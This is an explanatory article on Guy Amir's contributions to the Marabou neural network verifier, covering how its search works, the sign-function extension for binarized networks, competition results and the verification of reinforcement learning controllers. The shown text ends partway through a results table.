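# Guy Amir's work on the Marabou neural network verifier

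## What Marabou decides, and Amir's part in building it

Marabou is an open-source program for checking the behaviour of neural networks. A user supplies a network, a range of inputs and a statement about the outputs, and Marabou either proves that the statement holds for every input in the range or finds an input for which it is false. Two research groups do most of the development, Guy Katz's at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Clark Barrett's at Stanford University. Guy Amir, Katz's doctoral student from 2021 to 2024, was first author of the paper that extended Marabou to binarized networks, in which some or all weights and activations take only the values -1 and 1. He also used Marabou to check controllers, which are networks that choose the next action of a robot or another system.

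A neural network consists of layers of neurons, each of which holds a number. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the neurons in the layer before it, and most then apply an activation function. The most common one in this work is ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights from examples, so engineers don't write rules that someone could inspect, and testing covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

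That gap matters most in systems where a mistake can kill someone. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examines a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Certifiers had earlier tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network's inputs vary continuously, so no number of simulations can rule out a wrong advisory on an input that wasn't tested.

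### From a question to a query

A verification query consists of a network N, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) defines the task as deciding whether some input x satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)). Q normally describes the behaviour the user does *not* want. For example, each ACAS Xu network scores five possible advisories and selects the one with the lowest score. To show that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, the user sets P to restrict the inputs to such encounters and Q to require that "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. The solver then looks for an input that satisfies both conditions.

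If the verifier finds such an input, it answers SAT (satisfiable) and returns the input as a counterexample, which anybody can check by feeding it to the network. UNSAT means no such input exists, so the wanted property holds throughout the region P describes. Katz and colleagues got UNSAT on 42 networks for each of two properties about an aircraft directly ahead.

A SAT answer can also reveal a badly chosen property. Katz and colleagues checked whether "clear of conflict" could ever be the worst-scored advisory when the other aircraft was distant and much slower, and got SAT for 35 networks. The answers were correct, but the property was too strict, because the networks had a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory and this behaviour was acceptable.

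Marabou's developers distinguish two common types of query in its README. A reachability query checks whether inputs in a given range can produce an output outside the range that the user considers safe. A robustness query starts from one input, say a photograph that the network classifies correctly, and checks whether a small change to it can alter the output. Amir and colleagues, like most of the field, let P, the condition on the input, and Q, the condition on the output, be conjunctions of linear constraints, so checking whether any other label can win takes a separate query for each rival label.

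### How the search works

Marabou belongs to the satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) family of methods, which combine logical case analysis with a solver for a particular theory, here linear arithmetic. The encoding represents each neuron as a variable, except that a ReLU neuron gets two: b for the value before the function and f for the value after it. The weighted sums become linear equations, and P and Q become bounds and linear inequalities. Each ReLU neuron also adds the constraint f = ReLU(b), which is piecewise linear, meaning that it becomes linear once one of its two cases is fixed. In the active case, b ≥ 0 and f = b; in the inactive case, b ≤ 0 and f = 0.

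The Simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, handles linear constraints efficiently, but the ReLUs make the problem NP-complete. Splitting every ReLU into its two cases and solving each combination separately is impractical, because n ReLUs give up to 2^n combinations. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which give up to 2^300 combinations, or more than 10^90.

Reluplex (the name joins "ReLU" and "Simplex") puts the splitting off for as long as it can. It keeps one candidate value for every variable, tolerates violations for a while and corrects them one at a time, in the hope that most ReLUs will never need a split. Katz, Huang and colleagues, in *The Marabou Framework for Verification and Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced Marabou in 2019, set out the loop as five rules. At each step the program applies the first one that fits:

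1. If a piecewise-linear constraint has needed repair more than a set number of times, split on it: assume one case and store the other.
2. If the constraints have become contradictory, for instance because a variable's lower bound now exceeds its upper bound, undo an earlier split and try its other case. If there is no split left to undo, answer UNSAT.
3. If the current values violate a linear constraint, take a Simplex step.
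4. If they violate a piecewise-linear constraint, repair it.
5. Otherwise answer SAT.

A Simplex step changes one variable along with every variable that a linear equation ties to it, while a repair changes only b or f. Suppose b is -5 and f is 3. Since ReLU(-5) is 0, the pair is broken, and the program can either raise b to 3 or lower f to 0. Either change may violate a linear equation, which sends the loop back to rule 3. In the ACAS Xu experiments, Katz and colleagues allowed five repair attempts on a ReLU before splitting on it, a number they found by trial.

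The solver also tightens bounds as it searches, deducing narrower ranges for the variables. If the equations imply that b is at least 3, its ReLU must be active, and the solver can treat it as linear from then on without a split. This avoids many splits. On ACAS Xu, splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough for the solver to determine all the others from their bounds. Bounds also help with backtracking. If the solver finds a contradiction eight splits deep that stems from the fifth split, it can discard splits six, seven and eight together instead of working back through their alternatives.

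Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with four general SMT solvers and with Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, on eight simple queries over two ACAS Xu networks. Each query had a four-hour limit. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any of them. Gurobi solved three, and none of the SMT solvers solved more than two. According to its logs, Gurobi finished quickly when it needed no case splits and timed out whenever it needed them.

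The procedure is sound, meaning every SAT or UNSAT answer is correct, and complete, meaning every query gets one of the two answers given enough time. This is because the two cases of a ReLU cover all its possible values, so if both lead to contradictions there is no solution, and a finite network has only finitely many ReLUs to split. Marabou's first version accepted only piecewise-linear activation functions to keep this guarantee of termination.

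Reaching an answer can take a long time, though. For one ACAS Xu property, Reluplex returned UNSAT on 41 networks after about 110 hours of computation and 1.5 million splits, and it timed out on the other four. The code also lacks the mathematical procedure's guarantee of soundness. Exact arithmetic was too slow, so Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers, which round. Their program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 pivots (the exchanges of variables by which Simplex proceeds) and rebuilt its equations from the originals if the error exceeded one millionth. They acknowledged that this raises confidence in the answers without guaranteeing soundness.

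### A worked query

Take a network with one input x, two ReLU neurons and the output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x), and let x range over [-1, 2]. Can y reach 2.5? P is -1 ≤ x ≤ 2 and Q is y ≥ 2.5. The constraints are:

- b₁ = x and f₁ = ReLU(b₁)
- b₂ = -x and f₂ = ReLU(b₂)
- y = f₁ + f₂

Since b₁ lies in [-1, 2] and b₂ lies in [-2, 1], plain interval bounds place f₁ in [0, 2] and f₂ in [0, 1]. Their sum therefore lies in [0, 3], so these bounds don't rule out 2.5. They are loose because they add f₁ = 2, which requires x = 2, to f₂ = 1, which requires x = -1.

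Repairing the assignment doesn't work either. With x = 2, the network gives f₁ = 2, f₂ = 0 and y = 2, which is too small. Raising f₂ to 0.5 corrects the sum but violates the second ReLU, because b₂ is -2. Setting f₂ back to 0 satisfies the ReLU but makes the sum too small again. After a few rounds of this, the program splits on the second ReLU, the one it keeps having to repair.

In the active case b₂ ≥ 0, which means x ≤ 0, and f₂ = -x. Then b₁ = x is at most 0, so f₁ = 0 and y = -x, which cannot exceed 1. That contradicts y ≥ 2.5, and the program backtracks. In the inactive case x ≥ 0 and f₂ = 0. Now f₁ = x, which is at most 2, so y is at most 2: another contradiction. No untried case remains and the answer is UNSAT. (The function is simply the absolute value of x, whose maximum on this range is 2. Had Q been y ≥ 2, the answer would have been SAT, with x = 2.)

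Good bound tightening would make the split unnecessary, because it deduces bounds backwards from the output as well as forwards from the input. Since y ≥ 2.5 and f₂ ≤ 1, f₁ must be at least 1.5, so the first ReLU is active and x ≥ 1.5. Then b₂ ≤ -1.5, so the second ReLU is inactive, f₂ is 0, and y is at most 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5.

Katz and colleagues use the same equations for their running example, with a query that does have a solution: can an input in [0, 1] give an output in [0.5, 1]? They set every variable to zero and raise y to 0.5. The sum then forces f₁ up to 0.5, the repair of the first ReLU takes b₁ to 0.5, and the remaining equations carry x to 0.5 and b₂ to -0.5. Everything now holds, and the answer is SAT with x = 0.5 and not a single split. (They describe this network's output as always identical to its input. With the equations they print, that is true only for inputs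 of zero or more, which is all their query needs.)

### Who built what

Marabou is based at both Stanford and the Hebrew University because Katz moved from one to the other. According to his Young Academy of Europe profile, Katz was a postdoc at Stanford in 2016 and 2017, hosted by Barrett, and held a post at the Hebrew University from 2018. He developed Reluplex at Stanford with Barrett, David Dill, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, who all worked there. Their implementation was a proof of concept that relied on an outside program for the Simplex steps.

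Marabou followed two years later as a rewrite with its own Simplex code, support for the maximum function as well as ReLU, and a mode that divides a query into pieces for parallel solving. Amir is not one of the 2019 paper's 13 authors, but Marabou's design allowed newcomers to extend it. Each kind of piecewise-linear constraint is a separate class, with methods that check whether the current values satisfy it, propose repairs, list its linear cases and derive tighter bounds. A programmer can add a new function by writing these methods for it, without changing the main loop.

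Amir's first Marabou paper did that for the sign function. Amir, then a master's student at the Hebrew University, posted it in November 2020 with Haoze Wu, Barrett and Katz, and it appeared at the TACAS conference in 2021. Later that year, he followed it with a paper with Michael Schapira and Katz on verifying deep reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train a network to choose actions. His further studies included one on robot navigation at TACAS 2023, and he completed a doctoral thesis, *Efficient and Scalable Verification of Safety-Critical Systems*, in 2024.

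In July of that year, Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) presented *Marabou 2.0*, their paper on the current major version, at the CAV conference in Montreal. By then, a newer procedure, DeepSoI, had replaced Reluplex as the default way of searching for a solution within each case. The paper has 17 authors from six institutions. Wu is the corresponding author, Amir is eighth, and Katz and Barrett are last.

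Amir is now a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell University. Technion's May 2026 talk notice, *A Semantic Approach to Verifying Programmable Networks*, outlines a research agenda on computer networks rather than neural networks. *Deciding Serializability in Network Systems* (Amir, Barbone and colleagues, 2026) shows how to decide automatically whether every concurrent run of a program is equivalent to some run in which its tasks run one at a time. *NEST* (Larsen, Scalas and colleagues, including Amir, 2026) generates monitors that make network switches drop packets that violate a protocol.

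The Marabou 2.0 paper doesn't show how much of the program Amir wrote. Wu and colleagues describe Marabou as a whole without dividing the work among its authors, and their acknowledgements cover only funding. Amir is eighth in the list of 17 authors, which is no evidence of who wrote any given feature. The citations help a little. For the module that produces proofs of UNSAT answers, the paper cites 2022 work by Omri Isac, Barrett, Min Zhang and Katz, without Amir. It cites Amir's robot navigation study only as an application of Marabou. The repository has more detailed records of who did what. Its README directs readers to files named AUTHORS and THANKS, and its commit history attaches a name to each change.

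The clearest evidence of Amir's part in building Marabou is the work on the sign function. In their paper on it, Amir and three colleagues name the source files they wrote or changed: a new class for the sign constraint, the interface that imports networks from the TensorFlow library, the component that reasons about a network's layers, and the code that divides queries for parallel solving. They state that all of this went into the main Marabou repository. Amir's first authorship does not prove who wrote which line, but the paper ties him to identifiable parts of the program, which the 2.0 author list does not.

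## Adding the sign function so that binarized networks can be verified

Binarized networks store most of their weights in one bit each instead of the usual 32, and their activation function is sign(x), which is 1 if x is zero or more and -1 otherwise. Amir and colleagues cite figures of 32 times less memory and speed-ups of up to 58 times, which matter on small embedded devices. Binarized networks have the same safety and security problems as other networks, but Marabou could not verify them because it had no sign constraint.

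### Why SAT encodings fail on mixed networks

Designers usually build binarized networks from binary blocks. Each block computes weighted sums with weights of -1 and 1, rescales the results (a step called batch normalization) and applies the sign function, so that only -1s and 1s pass to the next block. A strictly binarized network consists only of these blocks and an output layer.

Earlier verifiers for these networks translated the whole network into a Boolean formula and passed it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true and false values that satisfy a formula. The translation works because a neuron with binary inputs and binary weights only has to count. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, write such a neuron as

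y ↔ (l₁ + l₂ + … + lₙ ≥ k)

where each l is one of the inputs or its negation. The neuron is on exactly when at least k of them are true.

A ReLU neuron may output a value such as 0.4 or 17.2, which a single true-or-false variable cannot represent. Yet networks that mix binarized and ordinary parts are common, because binarizing everything lowers accuracy. For example, Postovan and Erașcu (2023), in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, did not binarize the input to the first block of their traffic-sign classifiers because doing so drastically lowered accuracy. When Amir and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no method that could verify a partly binarized network.

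Marabou avoids the difficulty by treating every neuron's value as a real number. A sign neuron is then another piecewise-linear constraint, which can appear alongside ReLU and maximum constraints in the same query.

### The rules for a sign constraint

The extension represents each sign neuron by two variables, b for the input and f for the output, as Reluplex does for ReLU. At the start b has no bounds and f lies in [-1, 1]. The constraint f = sign(b) has two phases:

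- positive: b ≥ 0 and f = 1
- negative: b < 0 and f = -1

Bound tightening can fix the phase through either the input b or the output f. If the solver deduces that b is at least 0, the phase is positive. Because f can only be -1 or 1, any lower bound on f above -1 also makes the phase positive, and any upper bound on f below 1 makes it negative.

If the current values violate the constraint, one correction rule sets f to 1 when b is zero or more, and another sets f to -1 when b is negative. Both rules leave b unchanged, whereas a ReLU repair may change either variable.

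Amir and colleagues demonstrate the rules on a network with two inputs and a single sign neuron. In simplified notation, its equations are s = x₁ - x₂ + 1, b = 0.5s, f = sign(b) and y = 2f. The input condition P is 1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and -1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, and the output condition Q is y ≤ 5. The solver passes through three assignments:

| Assignment | x₁ | x₂ | s | b | f | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | -1 | -2 |
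| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | -2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Assignment 1 satisfies every linear constraint but violates the sign constraint, because b is positive and f is -1. The correction rule raises f to 1, which breaks the equation y = 2f. The linear rules then raise y to 2. All constraints now hold, so the answer is SAT.

The query is very easy because y can only be -2 or 2, so every input satisfies Q. Bounds alone would also have fixed the neuron's phase, because P makes s at least 1, which makes b at least 0.5 and the neuron always positive. If Q had been y ≤ 1, the solver could have returned UNSAT without a split.

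### What the constant ε costs

When repairs don't settle a sign constraint, the solver splits on it and tries each phase in turn. Splitting a ReLU constraint is simple because its two phases meet at b = 0, where both give f = 0. The sign function jumps at that point, so its negative phase requires the strict inequality b < 0. Marabou's Simplex engine works with non-strict bounds (≤ or ≥), and the split rule therefore replaces b < 0 with b ≤ -ε, where ε is a small positive constant.

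Inputs that put b strictly between -ε and 0 now fall outside both cases. If every counterexample to a property puts some neuron in that gap, and the solver splits on that neuron, it can return UNSAT even though a counterexample exists. A SAT result doesn't have this problem, because the final rule checks each f against the true sign of b.

For this reason, Amir and colleagues call their procedure sound and complete only if ε is small enough. Such an ε exists for any one query, because there are finitely many combinations of phases, and if a combination has a solution, the negative values of b in that solution are some definite distance below zero. But they give no way to compute this distance, and describe ε only as a constant that reflects the desired precision. Floating-point rounding also limits how small a useful ε can be. The problem is most serious where b depends on continuous inputs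 such as pixels, and mildest for neurons whose inputs are all -1 or 1, since b can then take only finitely many values.

### Four ways to shorten the search

Case splits multiply with the number of sign neurons just as they do with ReLUs, so the paper adds four optimizations. The simplest merges layers. In a binary block the weighted sum and the batch normalization are both linear, and two consecutive linear layers

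y = W₂(W₁x + B₁) + B₂

are equal to a single layer y = W₃x + B₃ with W₃ = W₂W₁ and B₃ = W₂B₁ + B₂. In the toy network, this turns s = x₁ - x₂ + 1 and b = 0.5s into b = 0.5x₁ - 0.5x₂ + 0.5, which saves one variable and one equation. In a full network the saving applies to every neuron in the layer.

A relaxation of the sign function gives tighter bounds before the search begins. Suppose b lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The graph of sign(b) consists of two flat pieces, and the smallest convex shape around them is a trapezoid with four edges:

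- f ≤ 1
- f ≥ -1
- f ≤ (2/(-l))·b + 1
- f ≥ (2/u)·b - 1

These constraints are linear, so a linear programming solver can compute the largest and smallest value of any neuron under them. The true range can't be wider, because the trapezoid contains every input-output pair the neuron can produce.

The paper's example has one input x in [-1, 1] and two sign neurons, whose inputs are b₁ = 3x + 1 and b₂ = -4x + 2. The output y is the sum of the neurons' outputs, f₁ and f₂. Interval arithmetic puts b₁ in [-2, 4] and b₂ in [-2, 6]. Neither neuron's phase is fixed, so f₁ and f₂ could both be -1, and the best lower bound on y is -2. The trapezoids add the constraints f₁ ≥ b₁/2 - 1 and f₂ ≥ b₂/3 - 1, which raise the lower bound on y to -8/9. The minimum under these constraints is at x = -1/3, where b₁ = 0, b₂ = 10/3, f₁ = -1 and f₂ = 1/9.

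The value f₂ = 1/9 is impossible in the real network, but the lower bound of -8/9 on y is still valid. Since each f is -1 or 1, y can only be -2, 0 or 2, so the bound rules out -2. This can be confirmed by hand, because y = -2 requires both f₁ and f₂ to be -1, but f₁ = -1 needs x < -1/3 and f₂ = -1 needs x > 1/2.

This method calls the linear programming solver twice for every neuron, so Marabou ran it only once per query. During the search it used symbolic bound tightening, which is cheaper. For each neuron v the program keeps two linear expressions in the network's inputs, a symbolic lower bound sl(v) and a symbolic upper bound su(v). Amir and colleagues extended the technique to sign neurons with the formulas

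sl(f) = (2/u)·sl(b) - 1 and su(f) = -(2/l)·su(b) + 1.

These keep the two sloping edges of the trapezoid and drop the flat ones. In the example above, they give y ≥ (1.5x - 0.5) + (-4x/3 - 1/3), which simplifies to y ≥ x/6 - 5/6, so y is at least -1 on [-1, 1]. This bound is a little looser than -8/9, but it also rules out y = -2 and needs no linear programming.

The remaining optimization concerns parallel solving. Marabou can divide a query into sub-queries, give each a time limit, and divide again those that run out of time. It did this by halving the range of an input, which works well for a network with a few inputs but poorly for an image with hundreds of pixels. The extension splits on a sign constraint instead, and chooses it by polarity:

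p = (u + l)/(u - l), for l < 0 < u.

If b lies in [-10, 10], p is 0 and the two halves should be about equally hard. If b lies in [-10, 1], p is -9/11, and the positive half is likely to be much easier, which leaves one processor idle while another struggles. The program looks at the first five undecided sign constraints, counting from the input side, because early splits tighten bounds in all later layers. It then takes the one with the smallest polarity. (Since p can be negative, "smallest" has to mean closest to 0.)

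In the main Marabou repository, the sign rules went into SignConstraint.cpp, the TensorFlow import into MarabouNetworkTF.py, and the polarity calculation into DnCManager.cpp. Layer merging and both kinds of bounds went into NetworkLevelReasoner.cpp, Layer.cpp and LPFormulator.cpp.

### Two experiments on small networks

Amir and colleagues first trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. It had six binary blocks with 220 neurons in total and classified 90% of the digits correctly. They call it strictly binarized, although they omitted the sign layer from its first block, which improved accuracy. They posed 500 robustness queries, 50 at each of ten perturbation sizes, and allowed 5,000 seconds per query on eight processor cores.

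With all four optimizations, Marabou solved 458 of the 500 queries. Without layer merging it solved 436, and without polarity-based splitting only 218. Turning off either the linear programming step or the symbolic bounds slightly raised the total, so on average these two took more time than they saved. But they helped on some UNSAT queries, where the full configuration solved one more than either reduced version. The authors could not yet explain the mixed results.

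The run without polarity went back to halving input ranges, on images with 784 inputs. The increase from 218 to 458 therefore combines the benefit of splitting on sign neurons at all with the benefit of choosing them by polarity, and the experiment can't separate the two. Also, the perturbation sizes run from 0.1 to 15, while brightness in these images runs only from 0 to 1. In half of the queries the size was 1 or more, so every pixel could take any value and Marabou only had to find some image with a different label.

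The other experiment tested the paper's main claim, that Marabou can verify a partly binarized network. XNOR-Net is an image-recognition architecture that combines sign layers with convolution layers and max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest of several values. The authors built a small XNOR-Net, with three filters in its first block and two in its second, and trained it on the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST. Its accuracy was a modest 71%. They ran 300 queries with perturbations from 0.05 to 0.3 and a two-hour limit on each query. Because of the MNIST results, they switched off the linear programming step and the symbolic bounds.

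Marabou solved 203 of the 300 queries and timed out on the other 97. It proved 138 queries UNSAT in 9 seconds on average, while the 65 SAT answers took 1,318 seconds on average. This gap is a weakness in a tool that people also use to find bugs, and the authors accepted that the search for counterexamples needed work. Larger perturbations should make counterexamples more common, yet Marabou found 15 among the 50 queries at size 0.05 and only 7 among the 50 at size 0.3. Timeouts rose from 12 to 23 between those sizes, so many of the unsolved queries probably had counterexamples that the search missed.

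The experiments show that the method can verify a mixed network, which no earlier tool had done. They give little evidence about how it performs on larger networks, and Amir and colleagues left a comparison with SAT-based tools for future work.

### Later comparisons and newer methods

Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, offered an alternative that also accepts partly binarized networks. Mixed-integer programming solves linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. They encode each sign neuron with a variable β that is 0 or 1:

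l·β ≤ b ≤ u·(1 - β) and f = 1 - 2β.

With β = 0 the neuron is positive, and with β = 1 it is negative. At b = 0 both values of β are allowed, so f may take either sign. This is the reverse of Marabou's gap, because the encoding misses no real behaviour but admits a false one. The worst result is a spurious counterexample, which the user can detect by running the network on it.

Their timings don't show which method is faster, because they compared their binarized networks only with full-precision ones, though they knew of Amir's extension. On MNIST, with a perturbation of 0.1, verification took 0.22 seconds on average for the binarized network and 5.47 seconds for the full-precision one. They had first reduced the images to pure black and white. The full-precision network was provably robust on 94% of the test images, compared with 88% for the binarized one.

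Postovan and Erașcu submitted a traffic-sign benchmark to VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, and it is the closest thing to a direct contest on large binarized networks. Its three networks have between 905,000 and 1.7 million parameters, compared with roughly 47,000 weights in Amir's MNIST network. They wrote that they could not use Amir's extension because it did not handle binarized convolution layers. That is hard to reconcile with the XNOR-Net experiment, whose network had such layers. Marabou also answered some of the benchmark's queries in the competition.

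In the final 2023 results, Marabou found valid counterexamples for 19 of the 45 queries, while α-β-CROWN, a verifier that uses graphics processors, found 42 and PyRAT found 8 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*). In 2024, α-β-CROWN found all 45, and Marabou has no entry for the benchmark (*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, 2024). Marabou doesn't appear in the 2025 results, where α-β-CROWN was the only tool to score on these networks, with 43 (Kaulen and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). It also isn't among the 13 tools listed for 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

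Marabou can find some counterexamples in networks far larger than those in the original paper, but a competitor was well ahead by 2023. The benchmark results provide no evidence of how well the tools can prove robustness. No tool proved any query UNSAT from 2023 to 2025, and in 2024 this was impossible because all 45 queries had counterexamples.

SAT-based methods for strictly binarized networks have also improved. Translating each neuron into ordinary Boolean clauses can produce millions of variables for a few hundred neurons. Yang and colleagues instead built the counting constraint directly into a SAT solver and made it produce a proof for each UNSAT answer. Their solver answered all 125 UNSAT robustness queries within 500 seconds each, and a formally verified checker confirmed 124 of the answers. The best solver that used ordinary clauses answered 77. They didn't run Marabou, so their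 work doesn't provide the comparison that Amir and his co-authors postponed.

Other recent papers take different approaches. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) treats verification as an optimization problem whose solver can stop once the sign of the best possible value is certain. *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) uses a formulation from quantum-inspired computing that minimizes a quadratic function of binary variables. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) studies how hard the problem is in theory for networks with sign activations. The networks in all three papers have binary activations throughout, so the papers don't address the mixed networks for which Amir and his co-authors designed their extension.

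### Sign constraints in Marabou 2.0

Sign is among the best-supported constraints in Marabou 2.0. According to Wu and colleagues, it works in the preprocessor, the component that reasons about layers, the main SMT solver, the interface to outside optimizers, and the module that produces proofs of UNSAT answers. The only component that doesn't support it refines approximations of curved functions such as the sigmoid, which is unnecessary for sign because case splits already handle it.

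Marabou has more limited support for quantized networks that use small integers instead of single bits. Users can encode these with two newer constraints, Round and Clip, but Marabou can't yet produce proofs for either.

DeepSoI, which replaced Reluplex as the default, supports every piecewise-linear activation function, including sign, so an ordinary run no longer relies on the correction rules from Amir's paper. The parallel mode still splits on neurons. By default, it divides input ranges only for networks with at most ten inputs and otherwise splits on piecewise-linear constraints. As of the 2024 paper, proof production did not work with parallel solving, so a user who wanted a proof about a binarized image classifier had to give up the kind of splitting that more than doubled the number of solved queries on MNIST.

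## Verifying reinforcement learning controllers with Marabou

The queries described so far concern one run of a network on one input. But a controller runs repeatedly, and each action it selects affects its next input. When a robot turns right, for instance, its sensors point somewhere new. Some failures, such as turning back and forth forever, only appear over several runs. Between 2021 and 2024, Amir and various co-authors found ways to express such behaviour as queries that Marabou can answer.

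### Turning several steps into one query

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) models a controller and its environment as a transition system, which consists of a set of states, some of them initial, and a relation T. A state is what the controller observes, which is the network's input. T(x, x′) holds if the network, given x, selects an action after which the environment can produce x′. The network is deterministic, but the environment may not be, so a state can have many successors.

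To cover k steps, the user puts k copies of the network into one query, with the same weights but separate variables. Constraints require each copy's input to follow from the previous copy's input and action, and the query also describes the violation. Marabou solves the query as if it were about one large network, and a SAT answer contains a sequence of k inputs.

The computation needed grows quickly with k, because k copies of the network have k times as many ReLUs that may need splitting. Aurora, a controller that sets how fast a computer sends data over the Internet, has 48 ReLUs, so five copies have 240.

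Many controllers receive a short history as their input. Aurora, for example, receives three statistics on each of its last ten decisions, or 30 numbers in all. At each step the oldest observation drops out, a new one comes in and the other nine move along by one place. Amir and his co-authors call this a sliding window, and they add equations that set the nine shared observations equal in neighbouring copies of the controller. The equations exclude sequences in which past observations change, and they shrink the search. Five copies of Aurora have 150 inputs, but the equations leave only 42 of them independent.

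### From k steps to runs of any length

A safety property holds if the system never reaches a bad state. A liveness property holds if the system always reaches a good state eventually, so only an infinite run can violate it.

Bounded model checking starts from the initial states and searches for a violation within k steps. An UNSAT result means that no violation exists within those steps, but one could still occur later. This was the main limitation of whiRL 1.0, an earlier tool from the same group, which could prove properties only under very strong assumptions, for example that every run ends after a few steps.

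Its successor, whiRL 2.0, which Amir, Schapira and Katz presented in the 2021 paper, adds k-induction. Here the sequence of k states may start anywhere, including in states that the system can never reach. For liveness, with G(x) meaning that x is a good state, the query is

∃ x₁, …, xₖ: T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ)

If the result is UNSAT, no k consecutive states can all lack the good behaviour, so every infinite run shows it again and again. For safety properties, the tool searches for a sequence of k states that ends in a bad one. An UNSAT result rules out every longer run to a bad state, and bounded model checking checks the shorter ones.

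A SAT answer to a k-induction query may be inconclusive, because the sequence might start in an unreachable state. So whiRL 2.0 alternates between the two methods and raises k by one whenever neither is conclusive. It uses Marabou as its back end, though Amir and colleagues designed it so that another verifier could replace Marabou.

### What whiRL 2.0 proved

The tool's three test cases all came from computer networking, where controllers are small and each input has a clear meaning. One of them, Aurora, should eventually raise its sending rate if conditions stay excellent, meaning that delays are low and data arrives as fast as it leaves. whiRL 2.0 proved this within seconds at k = 2, which shows that Aurora never goes two steps in a row without raising its rate under these conditions. A proof at k = 1 was impossible because whiRL 1.0 had already found excellent conditions in which Aurora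 lowers its rate.

Aurora should also eventually lower its sending rate when data leaves at least twice as fast as it arrives. Proving that it does required k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours. The proof covers only low-delay links, where the network discards surplus data instead of queuing it.

Pensieve selects the resolution of the next few seconds of an online video. whiRL 1.0 had neither proved nor refuted that Pensieve reduces the resolution when downloads are slow, but whiRL 2.0 proved a version of this with k = 1 in about 20 minutes. Amir and colleagues assumed four-second pieces of video that each take 4 to 15 seconds to download, and called these assumptions realistic. Their formal statement covers only cases where all eight previous pieces have the same download time, varied in steps of 0.1 seconds, and it concludes only that the highest resolution is never Pensieve's first choice.

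DeepRM assigns computing jobs to a cluster, and it should wait when the cluster is full. whiRL 1.0 had found cases in which it doesn't wait. For whiRL 2.0, the user replaced the exact load with the full range from empty to full, so one query covered every load. Within seconds, the tool proved that with five identical jobs in the queue, DeepRM always rates starting job 2 above waiting. The earlier counterexamples were therefore typical of DeepRM's behaviour on such queues, and a bias towards one position in the queue caused them.

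whiRL 2.0 can also search for a limit by bisection. To find out how sharply Aurora might wrongly cut its rate in excellent conditions, the tool tests whether a cut of a given size is possible, halves the remaining interval according to the answer, and repeats. Within seconds this gives a proven upper limit on the cut. The user chooses the output to bound and the relevant inputs, so Amir and his co-authors call the method semi-automatic.

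### The Turtlebot study

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues used Marabou to choose among hundreds of controllers for the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without a map. Each controller receives the distance to the nearest obstacle along seven lidar (laser) beams spaced 30° apart, plus the angle and distance to the target. It has two hidden layers of 16 ReLU neurons. Its three outputs represent moving forward 5 cm, turning left 30° and turning right 30°, and the robot takes the action with the highest output.

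A collision query needs only one copy of the network. It limits the front distance reading to at most 18.5 cm, which is too close for a forward step, and the other six readings to at least 20 cm, which leaves the robot room to turn. Marabou searches for readings in these ranges that make "forward" the highest output. Two similar queries cover obstacles 30° to the left or right.

Ideally, the study would also have proved that the robot always reaches its target, but this is hard to express without a map. Amir and colleagues instead looked for loops in which the robot turns forever on the spot. Suppose the readings, from left to right, are l₁ to l₇. After a right turn, each beam points where its right-hand neighbour pointed before, so the readings become l₂ to l₈ and only l₈ is new. The query for a left-right loop uses two copies:

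- Copy 1 receives l₁ to l₇, the target's angle a and its distance d. Its highest output is "right".
- Copy 2 receives l₂ to l₈, the angle shifted by a twelfth of a circle, and the same d. Its highest output is "left".
- All readings are at least 20 cm, and so is d, so the robot is neither blocked nor at its target.

The left turn restores the original readings and angle. A deterministic controller must then turn right again, so two steps are enough to prove an infinite loop. The copies have 18 inputs between them but only ten independent values: eight lidar readings, a and d. This works because the beams are exactly one turn apart. The researchers chose that spacing to make verification easier, and they note that it doesn't cause the loops, which can also occur with other angles.

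The study also tested for full circles, in which the robot turns the same way 12 times and ends where it began. These queries need 12 copies and 384 ReLUs.

The researchers trained controllers with three standard algorithms, DDQN, Reinforce and PPO, and kept 260 from each. All 780 had reached their target in at least 96% of training runs. The researchers checked six properties of each controller, for a total of 4,680 queries, each with a 12-hour time limit. Queries about collisions usually took seconds, queries about left-right loops took minutes, and queries about full circles took hours.

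| | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers that violated a collision property, of 260 | 260 | 256 | 236 |
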